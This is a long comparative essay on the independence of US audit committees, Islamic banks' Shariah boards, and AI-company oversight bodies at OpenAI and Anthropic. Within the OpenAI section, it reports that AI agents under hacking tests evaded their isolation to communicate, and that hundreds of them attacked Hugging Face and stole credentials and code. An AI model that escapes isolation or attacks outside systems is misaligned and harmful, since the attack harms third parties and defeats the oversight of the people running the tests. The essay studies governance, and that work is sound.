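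Some directors may have resigned because they no longer wanted the work or the risk, and Srinivasan could not distinguish them from directors whom companies pushed out. But a voluntary departure can still be a loss for a director who gives up a seat to escape the consequences of a scandal.

The courts penalized outside directors much less. Investors sued only 78 of the 2,016 outside directors, mostly those who had sold shares while the accounts were wrong. Audit committee members were no more likely to be sued than other outside directors. In every case with a known settlement, the company and its insurer paid the whole amount. The SEC took no action against any of the outside directors.

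The main threat to audit committee members is therefore damage to their careers. This threat could encourage them to prevent errors, but it may also discourage them from revealing errors they missed. A member who discovers that last year's accounts were wrong might keep more board seats by saying nothing, at least if nobody else is likely to find out.

Researchers could not easily repeat this study with Shariah scholars. A restatement is a public admission that the accounts were wrong, and Islamic banks have no equivalent for a mistaken fatwa. Even the Dana Gas case produced no finding on whether the scholars had been wrong.

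### Audit committees and Shariah boards compared

Firms pay both their audit committees and their Shariah boards, and have a large say in choosing them. But audit committees have much more outside support, which affects how far research on them applies to Shariah boards. If an audit committee misses an error, the company's auditor may still find it, and the auditor knows that an inspector may check its work. A stricter independence rule may therefore add little for audit committees. A Shariah board is often the only body that judges whether a product complies with Islamic law, so its independence could matter more.

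| | US audit committee | Shariah board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The full board of directors, usually on a nominating committee's advice | Usually the bank's directors or shareholders, sometimes with the central bank's approval |
| Who pays them? | The company, which may pay only directors' fees | The bank, which may also buy other services from them in some countries |
| Who can remove them? | The full board can change the committee, and shareholders can vote a director out | Usually the bank, though Pakistan has guaranteed a minimum term |
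| Who supplies the information? | Managers, internal auditors and the outside auditor; the committee can also hire its own advisers | Mainly the bank's managers and its internal Shariah department |
| What can it stop? | It can replace the auditor or decline to recommend the accounts | It can refuse a product, but may be unable to control how staff use an approved one |
| What does it publish? | A short annual statement | Usually an annual report on compliance, but seldom its refusals |
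| Are members legally liable? | Investors can sue them, but Srinivasan found that they rarely did | This depends on the country; no scholars were on trial in the Investment Dar or Dana Gas cases |
| Is there an agreed standard? | Yes, a separate organisation writes the accounting rules | Only in part: AAOIFI's standards are not compulsory everywhere, and schools of law differ |
| Is there an outside auditor? | Yes, every year | Not always for compliance with Islamic law; many boards rely on the bank's own staff |
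| Is there a public inspector? | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms, though not the committees themselves | Some central banks supervise how banks run their Shariah boards |

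## Disclosure rules and second reviews in Islamic finance and auditing

Regulators have tried to give Shariah boards some of the outside support that audit committees have. Several now vet the scholars banks appoint, restrict their dismissal and specify what a board must publish. Some have also added a second reviewer, either a national Shariah board that can overrule the bank's own or an outside firm that audits the bank's compliance with Islamic law.

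### AAOIFI's standards and national rules

AAOIFI writes Shariah standards on what Islamic law permits in products such as sukuk, and governance standards on how banks should choose and run a Shariah board. In December 2024 it approved five governance standards after seven public hearings (AAOIFI, 2024). They cover the overall framework, the appointment, work and reports of Shariah boards, and how the principles apply to a bank's subsidiaries.

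AAOIFI cannot enforce its standards, so enforcement depends on national regulators. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari'a Governance* (2017) requires Islamic banks to follow AAOIFI's Shariah standards. Pakistan applies the versions its central bank has adopted. According to the Central Bank of the UAE's *Guidance Note Re Annual Shari'ah Report of Internal Shari'ah Supervision Committee* (2020), scholars at UAE banks have had to treat the standards as a minimum since September 2018, the year after Dana Gas disowned its sukuk. A UAE scholar who refuses a buy-back promise like Dana's can now cite a compulsory standard. Malaysia relies on the rulings of a council at its central bank.

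### Appointing and dismissing scholars

The table compares Bahrain's rules with Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance* (2019), the Central Bank of the UAE's 2020 standard, and the State Bank of Pakistan's *Shariah Governance Framework for Islamic Banking Institutions* (2025).

| | Malaysia | Bahrain | UAE | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the directors' choice of scholars? | The central bank | Shareholders | The central bank's Higher Shari'ah Authority, then shareholders | The central bank |
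| How long is a term? | No set length, but no more than nine years in total | At least three years | At least three years, renewable | Three years, renewable once, then a gap of at least three years |
| What does a dismissal require? | The central bank's approval | Approval by the central bank and shareholders | Approval by the Authority, then shareholders | A listed reason, a hearing and the central bank's approval |
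| Who can overrule the scholars? | The Shariah Advisory Council | The central bank's own Shariah board | The Higher Shari'ah Authority | The central bank, advised by its Shariah Advisory Committee |

Under all four sets of rules, a bank would need the regulator's permission to dismiss a scholar for refusing a product. In Pakistan, the permitted reasons for dismissal concern the scholar's record, finances, honesty and conflicts of interest, and do not include refusing a product.

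Scholars have less protection when their terms come up for renewal, as the Korean evidence on auditors suggested. Malaysia does not fix the length of a term, and Bank Muamalat's *Duties and Responsibilities of the Shariah Committee* describes terms of two years. A scholar on two-year terms would need to be reappointed four times to serve the full nine years. In Pakistan a scholar normally needs to be reappointed once, and has no immediate renewal to lose during the second term. A Pakistani bank that decides against renewal must give the central bank its reasons at least three months before the term ends. Pakistan's rules will take time to have their full effect, because scholars already in office may finish their current term and then serve two more.

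The rules also differ on side income and other ties. The UAE bars scholars from providing other services to the bank. Malaysia bars anyone who has had a "significant business or other contractual relationship" with the bank in the past two years, but lets the bank's directors define "significant". Malaysia also encourages banks to give a Shariah scholar a seat on the board of directors, an arrangement Bahrain forbids. A scholar on the board would hear about new plans early, but would also share responsibility for profits, which a strict ruling might reduce.

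### National Shariah boards

When a Malaysian bank wants to add, for example, a new kind of late-payment charge to its car sales, its Shariah committee must apply any relevant ruling by the national Shariah Advisory Council. If the council has not ruled, or the committee cannot decide, the bank must refer the question to the council. The committee may be stricter than the council but not more lenient. If it is stricter, the bank must record the reasons, ask its directors for their views and notify the central bank immediately.

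A national council's rulings make fatwa shopping much less useful on the questions they settle, because a lenient scholar can no longer offer the bank an easier answer. The bank also does not appoint the council's members or pay them for a ruling. But if the council makes a mistake, every bank in the country can repeat it.

An AAOIFI governance standard encourages countries to create national boards. According to Zawya's *AAOIFI introduces its 100th standard as Governance Standard No 8*, AAOIFI expects these boards to adopt its Shariah standards, which would make practice more uniform within and across countries. Supporters quoted by Profit, a Pakistani business publication, expected the standard to increase confidence in Islamic finance.

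National boards differ in legal power. The Central Bank of the UAE describes its Authority's standards as binding and final. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Shariah Advisory Committee* describes the committee's role as advisory, and the central bank turns the committee's advice into binding instructions.

One objection to a national board is that it may face pressure from the state instead of from banks. The UAE's Authority exists under a Cabinet resolution and a federal law, and is part of a central bank that aims to promote the development of banking. Governments also borrow by selling sukuk, so a national board that rejected a common sukuk structure could make borrowing harder for its own government and slow the growth of an industry the central bank supports. This is a conflict of interest, although it does not prove that any particular ruling was wrong.

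It can also be hard to challenge a national board. Malaysian law requires judges to follow the Shariah Advisory Council on questions of Islamic finance. In 2019 the Federal Court upheld this requirement by five votes to four. The dissenting judges thought it gave the council a power that belonged to the courts.

Banks might also influence a national board if its members earn money from the industry. Malaysia reduces this risk by banning members of its council from serving banks. Even with the ban, experts on Islamic finance may want the industry to grow and may become more lenient to help it, as Usmani said earlier scholars had done.

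Another objection is that a single national ruling suppresses legitimate disagreement. On trading debts, for example, a customer may have good religious reasons for preferring either the Malaysian or the Gulf view. Malaysia partly meets this objection by letting a bank's scholars be stricter than the council. From January 2028, Pakistan will require each bank to appoint scholars from different schools of thought and will let each Shariah board member serve only one Islamic bank. Banks will therefore need to find more scholars and more varied ones at the same time.

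Bahrain restricts disagreement more directly. A scholar who votes against a ruling must not criticise it publicly, though the board's minutes record the dissent. The rule silences a dissenter who has read the contracts and heard the bank's explanation, although an outsider like Usmani could still criticise the product.

### External Shariah audits

A national board can decide whether a car sale is lawful on paper, but it does not check whether branch staff bought the car before they sold it. An external Shariah audit can check this. Before 2017, Bahrain required only a Shariah board and an internal Shariah function at Islamic banks, according to *Sharia governance in Bahrain* (2022). Its central bank then made annual external audits compulsory.

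In Bahrain, an Islamic bank's managers write a report on how they ensure compliance with Islamic law. An audit firm approved by the central bank tests these controls and examines a sample of transactions. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Appendix SG 1*, the auditor then gives an opinion on the managers' report and on whether the controls work. The auditor sends its findings to the audit committee, then to the Shariah board and management. It must finish before the Shariah board issues its annual report, so the scholars no longer have to rely only on the bank's employees.

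Sampling detects common breaches more reliably than rare ones. If staff sold cars too early in 10% of cases, a random sample of 50 files would almost certainly include at least one such case. If the rate were 2%, the sample would miss them all about 36% of the time.

The bank still pays the auditor, so the auditor has much the same conflict of interest as the scholars. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Standard Re External Shari'ah Audit for Islamic Financial Institutions* contains several safeguards:

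- The bank must change its audit firm at least every six years and the partner in charge every three years.
- The auditor may not sell the bank other services that would threaten its independence.
- The bank needs the central bank's consent to dismiss the auditor, and a difference of opinion is not a valid reason.
- The auditor must promptly report violations to the central bank and owes the bank no duty of confidentiality when it does so.

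These safeguards are weaker than the Gujarat system, which assigned auditors at random, because the bank still proposes an auditor to its shareholders. They also apply only if a UAE bank has an external Shariah audit, which is optional unless the central bank or the Authority orders one.

External auditors also have little power to question a lenient ruling. In the UAE, an auditor may not evaluate the scholars' rulings, and the scholars' opinion prevails if they disagree with the auditor about Islamic law. If a ruling conflicts with one from the national Authority, the auditor sends a special report to the scholars who made the ruling. Those scholars decide whether to accept the criticism, though the auditor may still have to report the matter to the central bank as a violation.

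Auditors in Pakistan have a somewhat better basis for criticism. They judge a bank's transactions first against the central bank's rules, including the AAOIFI standards it has adopted, and then against the national committee's rulings. The rulings of the bank's own scholars come last, and count only if they are consistent with the central bank's instructions. An auditor could report that a transaction broke the rules even though the bank's scholars had approved it.

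Banks may also object to paying for overlapping reviews. In response to industry comments, AAOIFI (2025) exempted institutions from its external Shariah audit requirement if they already have an audit under its auditing standards. The exemption saves money and still leaves the institution with an independent opinion on its compliance. It is reasonable if the remaining audit examines transactions as thoroughly as the separate one would.

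### What banks must publish

The next table shows what the Shariah governance rules require banks to publish. Other laws may require more, and banks can volunteer it.

| | Malaysia | Bahrain | UAE | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars' pay | No | The total for the board | No | No |
| Scholars' seats at other firms | No | No | No | No |
| Rulings | No | Those on standard products, with the evidence for them | Those on standard products and fees | No |
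| Refusals | No | No | No | No |
| Dissenting votes | No | No | No | No |
| Breaches | Material ones, with what the bank is doing about them | Those the scholars have found | A general reference to other reports, plus any breaches of national rules | Significant ones that are still unresolved |
| External Shariah audit report | No; the audit is optional | No; the audit is annual | Yes, if the bank has an audit | No; the audit is annual, but banks may not publish it yet |

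All four countries require Shariah boards to publish an opinion on whether the bank complied with Islamic law, but the wording limits what customers can learn from it. Malaysia allows two opinions. In the first, the board states that "nothing has come to" its attention suggesting a material breach, which could be true whether it checked hundreds of transactions or none. In the second, the board states that the bank complied overall but had a material breach that the bank has fixed or is fixing. A board that thought the bank was generally breaking Islamic law, or that managers were refusing to fix a breach, would have no approved way to tell the public.

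The UAE gives a bank's Shari'ah scholars a template for their report to shareholders, with a favourable opinion already written. The opinion makes an exception for breaches "as highlighted in the relevant reports", but many of those reports are internal. The template also states that the scholars worked independently and with management's support, and they can add anything that affected their independence. The Higher Shari'ah Authority must approve the report before shareholders see it. It could use this power to make a bank admit a breach or to keep an embarrassing one out of the report.

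Customers learn very little from a favourable report if nearly every bank publishes one. Suppose 10 of 100 banks have serious breaches, and eight of those 10 receive a favourable report, as do the other 90 banks. A customer who sees a favourable report can be 92% confident that the bank has no serious breach, compared with 90% before reading it.

Pakistan's template is better because it requires scholars to state "whether or not" the bank complied on several points, including whether they had enough resources to do their job. They must also list significant problems they raised with managers that remain unresolved. A customer who saw the same problem in two annual reports would have reason to think the scholars could not make managers act. Under Malaysia's wording, the problem might appear only as one the bank was fixing.

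An outside scholar can read the reasoning in Bahrain's published rulings and compare it with AAOIFI's standards or with another bank's rulings. The rulings would not reveal fatwa shopping, though, because banks do not have to publish refusals.

Bahrain's disclosure of total pay is less helpful. Customers can learn that the bank pays its scholars, which they probably knew, but not whether one scholar earns far more than the others or depends on the bank for most of their income. A list of each scholar's pay and other seats would help outsiders judge this. Kachkar and Yilmaz found that many banks did not even name their scholars.

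Regulators receive much more information than customers do. In Pakistan, a Shariah board must record its reasons for allowing or disallowing a product, along with any dissent, and send its minutes to the central bank, the State Bank of Pakistan, within 15 days of confirming them. The State Bank should therefore have records of many of the refusals that a researcher would need to measure fatwa shopping. It also receives each departing scholar's reasons for leaving. If it published the number of products that each board approved, changed or refused, outsiders could at least see which boards never refused a product.

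### When an auditor resigns

A US listed company that changes auditors must file a public report with the SEC within four business days. The report has to cover:

- whether the company dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned
- whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change
- any serious disagreement about the accounts or the audit in the last two financial years, even if they resolved it
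- certain other problems the auditor raised, such as no longer being able to trust what managers told it.

The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and must publish that letter. An auditor who disagrees can explain why.

Super Micro Computer, a US server maker, filed such a report on 30 October 2024. It disclosed that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned six days earlier, before finishing its first audit of the company. In July the auditor had raised concerns about the company's governance and internal controls, and about whether it was receiving complete information. The directors then set up a special committee to investigate. The auditor came to doubt, from what it learned during that investigation, that the directors, including the audit committee, could act independently of the chief executive.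 It would no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it, or be associated with the company's accounts.

Super Micro said in the same filing that it disagreed with the decision to resign and did not expect to have to correct its past results. Its shares fell by about a third that day.

The auditor may have been too pessimistic. In December the special committee reported finding no evidence of misconduct by managers or directors. A new auditor approved the accounts the following February, and the company did not restate its earlier results, though it reported weaknesses in its internal controls. Within a week of the resignation, investors knew from the filing what the dispute was about and could ask further questions, although they could not tell from it who was right.

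If a scholar resigned from an Islamic bank in Malaysia because managers kept giving misleading descriptions of its products, both the scholar and the bank would have to tell the central bank the reason within 14 days. In the UAE, the Higher Shari'ah Authority would have to approve the resignation before it took effect, and the request would then go to the shareholders. None of the four countries' Shariah governance rules would require the bank to tell its depositors why the scholar had left, though they might notice months later that the scholar's name was missing from the annual report.

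The US rules also deal with opinion shopping. If, before hiring its new auditor, a company consulted it about a matter that the old auditor had disputed, the company must disclose the issue and the new auditor's view. In the earlier example of goods shipped in December, investors would learn that the new auditor had given an opinion on the disputed sale before it was hired. But if the company had also asked two other firms and both had refused to support its accounting, it would not have to disclose this.

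These disclosures do not prevent opinion shopping. US companies already had to report auditor changes in the 1990s, when Lennox found signs of it. A company can also dismiss its auditor without giving a reason if there was no reportable disagreement, and many auditors' letters just confirm the company's account. But Lennox could not have done his study without such disclosures.

A similar rule for Islamic banks could help scholars speak up after resigning, which an adviser told Ullah they rarely did. If every departing scholar had to file a letter, writing one would no longer look like a personal attack on the bank. The main risk is that an alarming but mistaken letter could do more damage to a bank than to a server maker, because depositors can withdraw their money quickly. A regulator might reasonably read the letter first and give the bank a few days to reply, as long as the scholar's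 wording stayed the same.

Even then, a bank that chose a lenient scholar from the start and kept renewing the appointment would have no departure to report.

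## Oversight boards at AI companies

Investors can usually read about an auditor's resignation from a US listed company within days, but members of AI companies' oversight bodies have had no similar channel for disclosure. Most of what the public knows about these bodies comes from resignations, court testimony, agreements with regulators and, since October 2026, one company's filing to sell shares.

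### Four early bodies

An oversight body can fail without being captured if the company closes it, acts without its approval, or defeats it when it tries to use its power. A captured body may well last longer than an independent one, since the company has no reason to close it.

Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in April 2019, nine days after announcing it. The council's eight members could advise the company on subjects such as face recognition but could not block anything. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The council never met, so it is unknown how Google would have responded to advice it disliked.

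DeepMind Health, a unit of the Google-owned lab DeepMind, made an app that warned hospital staff about patients with kidney injuries. In 2016 it appointed nine outside reviewers, initially unpaid, who could question staff, hire experts and publish what they found, but could not stop a project. Their second report, in June 2018, pressed the unit to explain how it would make money and how it would stay independent of Google's parent company. That November DeepMind announced that the app's team would move to Google. It disbanded the panel as a result, saying that it had designed the panel for a British unit and not for a global business.

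Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but Axon followed its advice in 2019 not to put face recognition in the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against letting police test a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon bypassed the board and announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned. Axon suspended the project within days, and the resignations may have influenced it more than the board's vote had.

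A nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI in November 2023, when four of its members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

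This was a defeat for the directors. In the approval inequality, d is the extra chance of losing a seat after a refusal. It was high for these directors because the company was worth little without its staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success. Under the board's formal rules, d should have been close to zero, because the directors chose their own successors and no shareholder could vote them out.

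OpenAI may also have come close to bypassing an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one former executive's recollection, but it illustrates how a board that relies on managers to send it work cannot refuse a model that nobody submits. Some Gulf scholars similarly could not refuse products that banks launched without asking them.

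### The members of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation's board, which includes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chooses the committee's members. The research on audit committees found that chief executives can influence such choices even when they have no formal role in them.

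The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for the committee in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's new corporate structure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the chair may not be a director of the company, but the other members may. At the time, the other three members were all directors of the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

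Sitting on both boards creates a conflict of interest. A director might approve a sales plan that assumes a model will launch in March, then have to decide in February whether the model is safe enough. To address this, the agreement legally requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues.

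The duty should help a director who wants to refuse, because shareholders could not easily complain that the refusal cost them money. It is less useful against bias that directors do not notice in themselves. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide this training, so the company helps train its overseers.

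Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the committee a second member without a seat on the company's board, where he is a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) had given the foundation a year to have at least two directors without a company seat, and he was appointed a few weeks before that deadline. California's wording may be stricter because it requires a "current" director other than the chair to serve only the nonprofit, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up the company seat. If the committee's other members have not changed, three of the five are still company directors.

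Christiano also works for the US government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. These recusals don't limit his work on the committee. They prevent him from testing a model for the government that he would also have to judge for OpenAI, but they deprive the government of an expert on such tests.

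Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. That job would not have disqualified him under the 1999 rules for audit committees, which covered only the previous three years. He was also one of the first trustees of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a rival lab, and served until 2024. AI safety may have the same problem as Islamic finance, where few people had the necessary combination of expertise and firms kept appointing the same ones.

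### Money and removal at OpenAI

The two agreements contain no rule on what committee members may earn or who may pay them. They require OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies but have no equivalent of the ban on side fees to audit committee members.

Not For Private Gain raised a related concern about the foundation's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website. A customer may want a new model as soon as possible, and both men can help decide who sits on the safety committee.

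The foundation's own financial interest is far larger than any member's fee. It held about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, when the restructuring took effect, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research and its other causes.

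This pressure could affect even a member who doesn't care about money, as could the threats Ullah heard about to close a bank's Islamic business. Under the mission-only duty, directors must disregard shareholders' profits, but a director could sincerely think that the foundation's charity is part of the mission.

The agreements guarantee members of OpenAI's committee no fixed term, and the foundation can replace them without anyone's permission. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but replacing a member would not change that authority. Delaware requires notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and it is unclear whether replacing one member would count. Shariah scholars in Pakistan have much stronger protection against dismissal.

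### What OpenAI's committee knows

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. Unlike a Shariah scholar on a bank's board of directors, he can hear about plans early without sharing responsibility for profits. But he still depends on what managers know and what they tell the directors.

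In July 2026, OpenAI's own managers did not know enough about what its models were doing. The company was testing the models' hacking abilities when about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

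The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in June. Either nobody did, and it could not use its powers when they were most needed, or somebody did, and it let the tests continue. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is a reasonable job for it, but the investigation should also cover what the committee knew.

The committee's part-time members have no known dedicated staff. Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the new arrangement, particularly if the committee could hire people. California's agreement makes this possible by requiring the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board has the final say.

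A shortage of staff would therefore be partly the foundation's own choice. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, and Not For Private Gain agrees that the nonprofit is not designed to do that research. Still, a chair who thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a charity may be slow to ask for inspectors.

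### What OpenAI's committee has stopped

In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would exercise the power to delay a release "along with the full board". The 2025 agreements give the committee its own authority to require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes all the company's risk thresholds. This authority is a strength because it lets the committee decide that the company's own standard is too low, whereas an external auditor at a UAE bank has to accept the Shariah board's interpretation of the law.

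Few uses of this power are publicly known. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about the two formal requests for delay, which might otherwise still be unknown to the public.

OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company presented the decision as its own. The committee may have insisted on it, agreed with it or had little to do with it, and each would imply something different about the committee's independence.

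The committee is also partly responsible for the standard that models have to meet. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the company's safety framework. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and was supposed to be reviewed at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found it unchanged 17 months later. The framework contained no safeguards for models in the highest risk tier, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that tier.

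In August 2026 the company announced that its model Astra might have reached that tier for cyberattacks. It promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and slowed some training in the meantime. Slowing down was sensible, but a committee that approves the framework could have asked for the missing part a year earlier.

### The dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit control

Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. One, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. This was too strong, as the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier. The dismissal supports a slightly different criticism, that the nonprofit tried to impose its values and failed.

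According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw the mission-only duty and the committee's power to halt releases as two good points in the result. Hedley thought the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors was worth much less while the two boards were almost identical, because the directors would have to dismiss themselves.

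OpenAI's defence depends on the people as well as the rules. The foundation describes Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argues that governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Kolter testified that the company had not pushed back against delays, which also supports OpenAI, though only weakly if the delays did it little harm.

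Both sides expect a test when OpenAI goes public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement on the grounds that the company's structure was lowering its valuation. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, which gives the committee outside protection that most Shariah boards lack. The strength of that protection depends on who is attorney general and how much the state wants OpenAI to stay.

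### How Anthropic's trust works

The oversight body at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is further removed from individual decisions. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds Class T stock, which lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The stock earns no money and generally carries no other vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public.

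Trustees who thought a new model was too dangerous to release could advise the board to stop it and, if the board ignored them, replace most of the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can stop company decisions, but the powers summarised in the filing are indirect. The power to replace directors is a serious threat in a long dispute, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for the following week.

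Reviewing risks is more naturally the job of a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic manager. The trust elected both, and they have some protection from the people they supervise because the trustees can reappoint or remove them.

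Anthropic created the trust because it thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. That legal form allows the company to balance profit against the public interest, but the law makes its directors answer only to shareholders. The trust is supposed to make most directors answer to people who have no money at stake. This addresses a weakness of audit committees, whose members may owe their seats to the chief executive.

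The trust's majority was less secure in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust could elect four of the seven directors but, as of early October, had left one of those seats empty. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Dario Amodei could break a tie, so the trust's three directors could not win a vote against him and the other two until the trustees filled the seat.

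### The trustees

Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms. The company chose the first five in 2023, and by October 2026 only one of them remained: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and now chairs the trust. The high turnover could prevent trustees from becoming too friendly with management, but it could also mean that few stay long enough to understand the company.

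The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026) called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. None of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety, although Stubbs advises the US government on science and national security.

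Research on audit committees partly supports the criticism that the trustees need more technical expertise, because having members who understood accounts brought more consistent benefits than full independence did. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and an experienced outsider may do that well without being able to read a model's test results. The trustees' lack of technical expertise would matter more if the directors they chose lacked it too.

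Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the share filing describes them as "financially disinterested". This removes the largest conflict of interest, since a small holding in a fast-growing lab could be worth far more than a director's fee. A trustee might still depend on the fee, however. The approval inequality implies that a modest fee would put little pressure on someone like Bernanke and more on a trustee with less income from elsewhere.

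### The founders' vote

Anthropic's seven founders will control almost everything else that shareholders decide. Before the share sale, a company they own will receive a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes, however many shares the public buys. The founders can use those votes to elect every director the trust does not choose.

If most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree, their share will vote in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. It carries no right to profits, so the founders can keep control while giving away nearly all their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL expects, each founder's holding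 would be worth roughly $20 billion on Lichtenberg's figures. Even the remaining fifth would give each founder a large personal interest in the company's success.

The founders argue that investors might otherwise force Anthropic to put profit before safety. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is a plausible reason to limit investors' power, but an oversight body also has to judge the managers, and two of the founders are the chief executive and the president. Founders could use the same 50.1% to launch a dangerous model or to delay it.

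Because the trust controls the election of most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees still choose their own directors, but Amodei can influence which candidates they hear about by helping to run the search.

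### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust intended a large enough majority of stockholders to be able to change it without the trustees' consent, as they explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). One way to do this under an earlier version of the company's charter required a majority of the founders' voting shares, among other conditions, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. In June 2026, Fortune still described a supermajority of investors as a kill switch for the trust.

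The charter that loops examined in October had no such provision. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, so loops presumed that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The share filing then introduced Class E stock for employees other than the founders. It carries votes on only a few matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the power to override the trust would belong largely to people whose work it is supposed to oversee. Anthropic's employees could then reverse a board's decision by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

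Some kind of override is defensible. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless, or fall under the influence of a government or a rival, and someone would need a lawful way to remove them. Employees may be better judges of a lab's safety than distant investors, but they have shares and salaries to protect, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive. An override that needed the agreement of a court or an attorney general would guard against bad trustees without giving the company's own people the final decision.

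Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the upcoming share sale to strain the arrangement, because public investors will have paid for shares in a company they cannot control. So far the trust's visible decisions have been appointments. Choosing respected directors shows that the trust works as designed in quiet times, but removing a director the founders wanted to keep would be a harder test.

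### Google DeepMind's councils

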